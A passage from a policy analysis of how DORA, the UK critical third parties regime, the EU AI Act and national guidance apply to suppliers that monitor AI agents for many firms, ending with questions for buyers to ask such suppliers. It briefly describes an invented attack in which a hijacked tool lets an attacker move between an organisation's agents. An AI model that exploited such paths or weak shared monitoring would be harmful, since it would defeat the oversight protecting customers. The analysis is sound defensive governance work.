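Article 30 lists what the contracts must contain. For services that support critical or important functions, they must give the customer the right to inspect and audit the supplier. If that would affect other clients' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. This is reasonable, because the airline wouldn't want the bank's auditors reading its traces. But it also gives the bank a weaker right to check a shared service than one it uses alone. The article doesn't specifically require a supplier to keep its customers separate from one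 another.

EU supervisors directly oversee only the suppliers they designate as critical. They published their first list on 18 November 2025, after compiling it starting with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They considered, among other factors, how much the financial system relied on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it (PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*).

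The list has 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as big cloud companies, data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms. None seems to specialise in overseeing AI agents, but AWS and Microsoft are on the list and sell agent oversight, so the regime partly covers oversight providers.

Being on the list doesn't show that supervisors have examined AgentCore Policy or Agent 365 in particular. AWS's listing also doesn't extend to the start-ups that run on AWS, so supervisors could inspect AWS thoroughly and never see the code that a monitoring company uses to separate the bank from the airline.

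### The UK's critical third parties

The UK has a similar regime with a shorter list of companies. On 10 July 2026 the Treasury announced that it had designated the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and the designations took effect three days later. More designations will follow, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee these companies jointly.

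The regime addresses a risk that closely matches the concern about shared oversight. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that a failure at one of these suppliers could affect many firms or markets at once. The suppliers must now follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that regulated financial firms already follow.

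But the regime exists to protect financial stability, and many cross-tenant failures wouldn't threaten that stability. Suppose a small supplier oversees refunds for ten banks and an intruder copies all their traces. The breach might expose thousands of people's complaints, but nobody would doubt that the banks could pay their debts, so the Treasury would have little reason to designate the supplier.

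British banks can't pass their duties to a designated supplier either. Thomas points out in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that they keep every outsourcing and resilience obligation they had before. The new oversight could even lead a bank to check its supplier less, because it assumes the regulator has already done so.

A supplier that serves banks in London and Frankfurt may have two sets of supervisors. In January 2026, UK and EU regulators signed an agreement to coordinate their work on critical suppliers and reduce the risks from cyberattacks and outages, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

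### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Rules for other high-risk systems start in 2028.

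Annex III includes recruitment and decisions about creditworthiness. The bank's complaints agent probably isn't covered, since refunding a duplicate fee isn't on the list. The recruitment agent is probably covered if it filters or ranks applicants.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can monitor, override and stop it. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supplier's monitor model could help those people but couldn't replace them. The bank might be able to hire outside staff for the work, but it would keep the legal duty. The people overseeing the system also need an off switch that works during an outage at the supplier.

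Article 26 also requires the company to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. LangSmith's hosted version keeps traces for up to 180 days, but six months is at least 181 days. A company with no other logs could therefore miss the minimum. Exporting a copy would solve this, though the company would then have to protect the copy.

The Act affects some oversight suppliers indirectly. Article 25 requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply. If the bank built its recruitment agent around a rented policy engine, it could use this requirement to demand details of how the engine works. These articles don't specifically address one customer's data reaching another.

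### What official guidance says about shared services

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends a centralised policy decision point that checks every request an agent makes, several independent monitoring systems that check each other, and overlapping controls so that no single failure defeats them all.

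A company that rents everything from one supplier would follow the first recommendation but not the second. The bank could follow both by renting its policy engine and comparing the engine's log with the bank's own payment records.

The agencies don't mention tenants or discuss what happens when one supplier oversees many organisations' agents. In their closest example, which is invented, an organisation connects an outside scheduling tool to its customer support agent, and an attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at the start, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. All of those agents belong to one organisation, but poor separation inside a shared service could allow the same movement between companies.

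The example also gives the bank a reason to save its last good rules, rather than old decisions, for use in an outage. The agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and to keep some functions working when others fail. A plan that allows lookups and holds large refunds fits these aims, but Copilot Studio's default of failing open does not.

Their advice on monitoring creates a risk that they don't follow up. They want organisations to record prompts, tool calls, memory and the agent's internal reasoning, but they also warn that collecting so much sensitive data in one system attracts attackers. Their warning is about the agent's own system, though it applies at least as strongly to a supplier that stores such records for hundreds of companies.

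Finally, the agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that reads account histories and pays refunds arguably fails that test, however well the bank oversees it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, warns that responsibility becomes unclear when several companies help run an agent. It advises organisations to define what each outside vendor is responsible for. It also accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent when there are many, which is one reason companies rent automated oversight.

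The January version of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI lists five types of harm, including data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It attributes breaches to attackers who exploit agents and to agents that fail to recognise sensitive data. The list doesn't specifically mention a supplier that mixes up its customers. A May update added practices for third-party agents and for systems with several agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

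In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026) and asked for comments on agent security and on a paper about agents' identities and permissions. The identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing access-control standards could apply to agents inside a company. That would help the bank limit its own agents, but it wouldn't address whether a supplier keeps the bank separate from the airline.

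NIST's work isn't binding, but its frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers ask for, according to Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards*. A standard test of separation between tenants would therefore be useful even if no law required it.

### Flaws that customers may never hear about

A supplier can fix a hosted service without announcing it, so the bank may never learn that the airline had access to its traces for a month.

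Data protection law closes only part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach to that customer without undue delay, but an unexploited flaw usually isn't a breach. A supplier with poor logs is also less likely to find evidence of a breach, so it may have less to report than a competitor with good ones.

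Practice has improved somewhat. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. The Entra flaw of 2025 received one, and its public record, Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), rates the severity at 10 out of 10. The record also has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning the flaw exists only in a service the supplier runs.

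The record contains little else. Its description repeats the title. A customer couldn't tell from the record that an outsider might have taken control of nearly any company's tenant, how long that had been possible, or what to look for in old logs. The most useful item is a link, added by CISA, to the researcher's account. The record appeared seven weeks after Microsoft's worldwide fix.

The best argument for a law requiring suppliers to publish such flaws is that customers often have to act even after the supplier fixes the flaw, as when Cosmos DB customers had to replace their keys. Buyers also need a fairer way to compare suppliers than relying on the flaws that outside researchers happen to publish.

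The objections to publishing flaws are fairly strong too. If the bank has 200 suppliers and each publishes five flaws a year, its staff will receive 1,000 notices, most of which require no action. Details of a repaired flaw can help attackers find a similar one at a competitor. A supplier that searches hard for its own mistakes would look worse than one that never searches, so some might search less.

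A narrow rule could require suppliers to notify customers only of flaws that let one tenant reach another's data or settings, and only after the repair. The notice would give the dates of exposure, the kinds of data within reach, the logs the supplier checked and anything customers should do. This rule would produce far fewer notices than a broader one, and they would leave out most of what an attacker wants. It wouldn't address suppliers that never look for flaws, so buyers should also ask about testing. Neither DORA's list of contract terms nor the AI Act's logging duties require such a notice.

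### Questions for a supplier

A large bank can write the answers to these questions into its contract. A small company usually has to accept the standard terms, but it can still ask the questions before it pays. The first question is probably the most revealing, because a supplier that can't say which of its credentials reach every customer is unlikely to be protecting those credentials well.

| Question | Rule or case behind it | What a good answer includes |
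|---|---|---|
| Which of your internal credentials work for more than one customer? | Smithery's hosting credential; the signing key in Cosmos DB | A short list, with an expiry date for each and a tested way to replace it |
| Do our restrictions apply to your own staff and services, and can we see a log of their access? | Entra's actor tokens; the Storm-0558 intrusion | Yes to both, without a more expensive licence |
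| When did someone last try to cross from one customer account to another? | SOC 2 criteria don't prescribe this test; LangSmith's flaw was in internal functions | A date, a summary, and a list of features launched since |
| Will you tell us about a repaired isolation failure if you found no misuse? | The sparse public record of the Entra flaw | A clause in the contract with a deadline |
| What can we inspect, and what do we get if other customers' rights prevent it? | Article 30 of DORA | Named alternatives, such as an audit that several customers share |
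| Which updates and rules reach all your customers at once? | Google Cloud's outage in June 2025 | Staged releases for rules as well as code |
| What do our agents do if your check is late or unavailable? | The six agencies' advice on safe defaults; Copilot Studio's default | A setting for each type of action |
| How long do you keep our logs, and can we export them? | Article 26 of the AI Act; LangSmith's 180-day limit | More than six months, or an automatic export |
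| Where else do you keep copies of our data? | Together AI's saved prompts; Cursor's old traces | Every copy, including those for testing, with a deletion date |
| How much could you pay if all your customers claimed together? | The Drift thefts, which affected more than 700 organisations | The insurance limit for all claims in a year |
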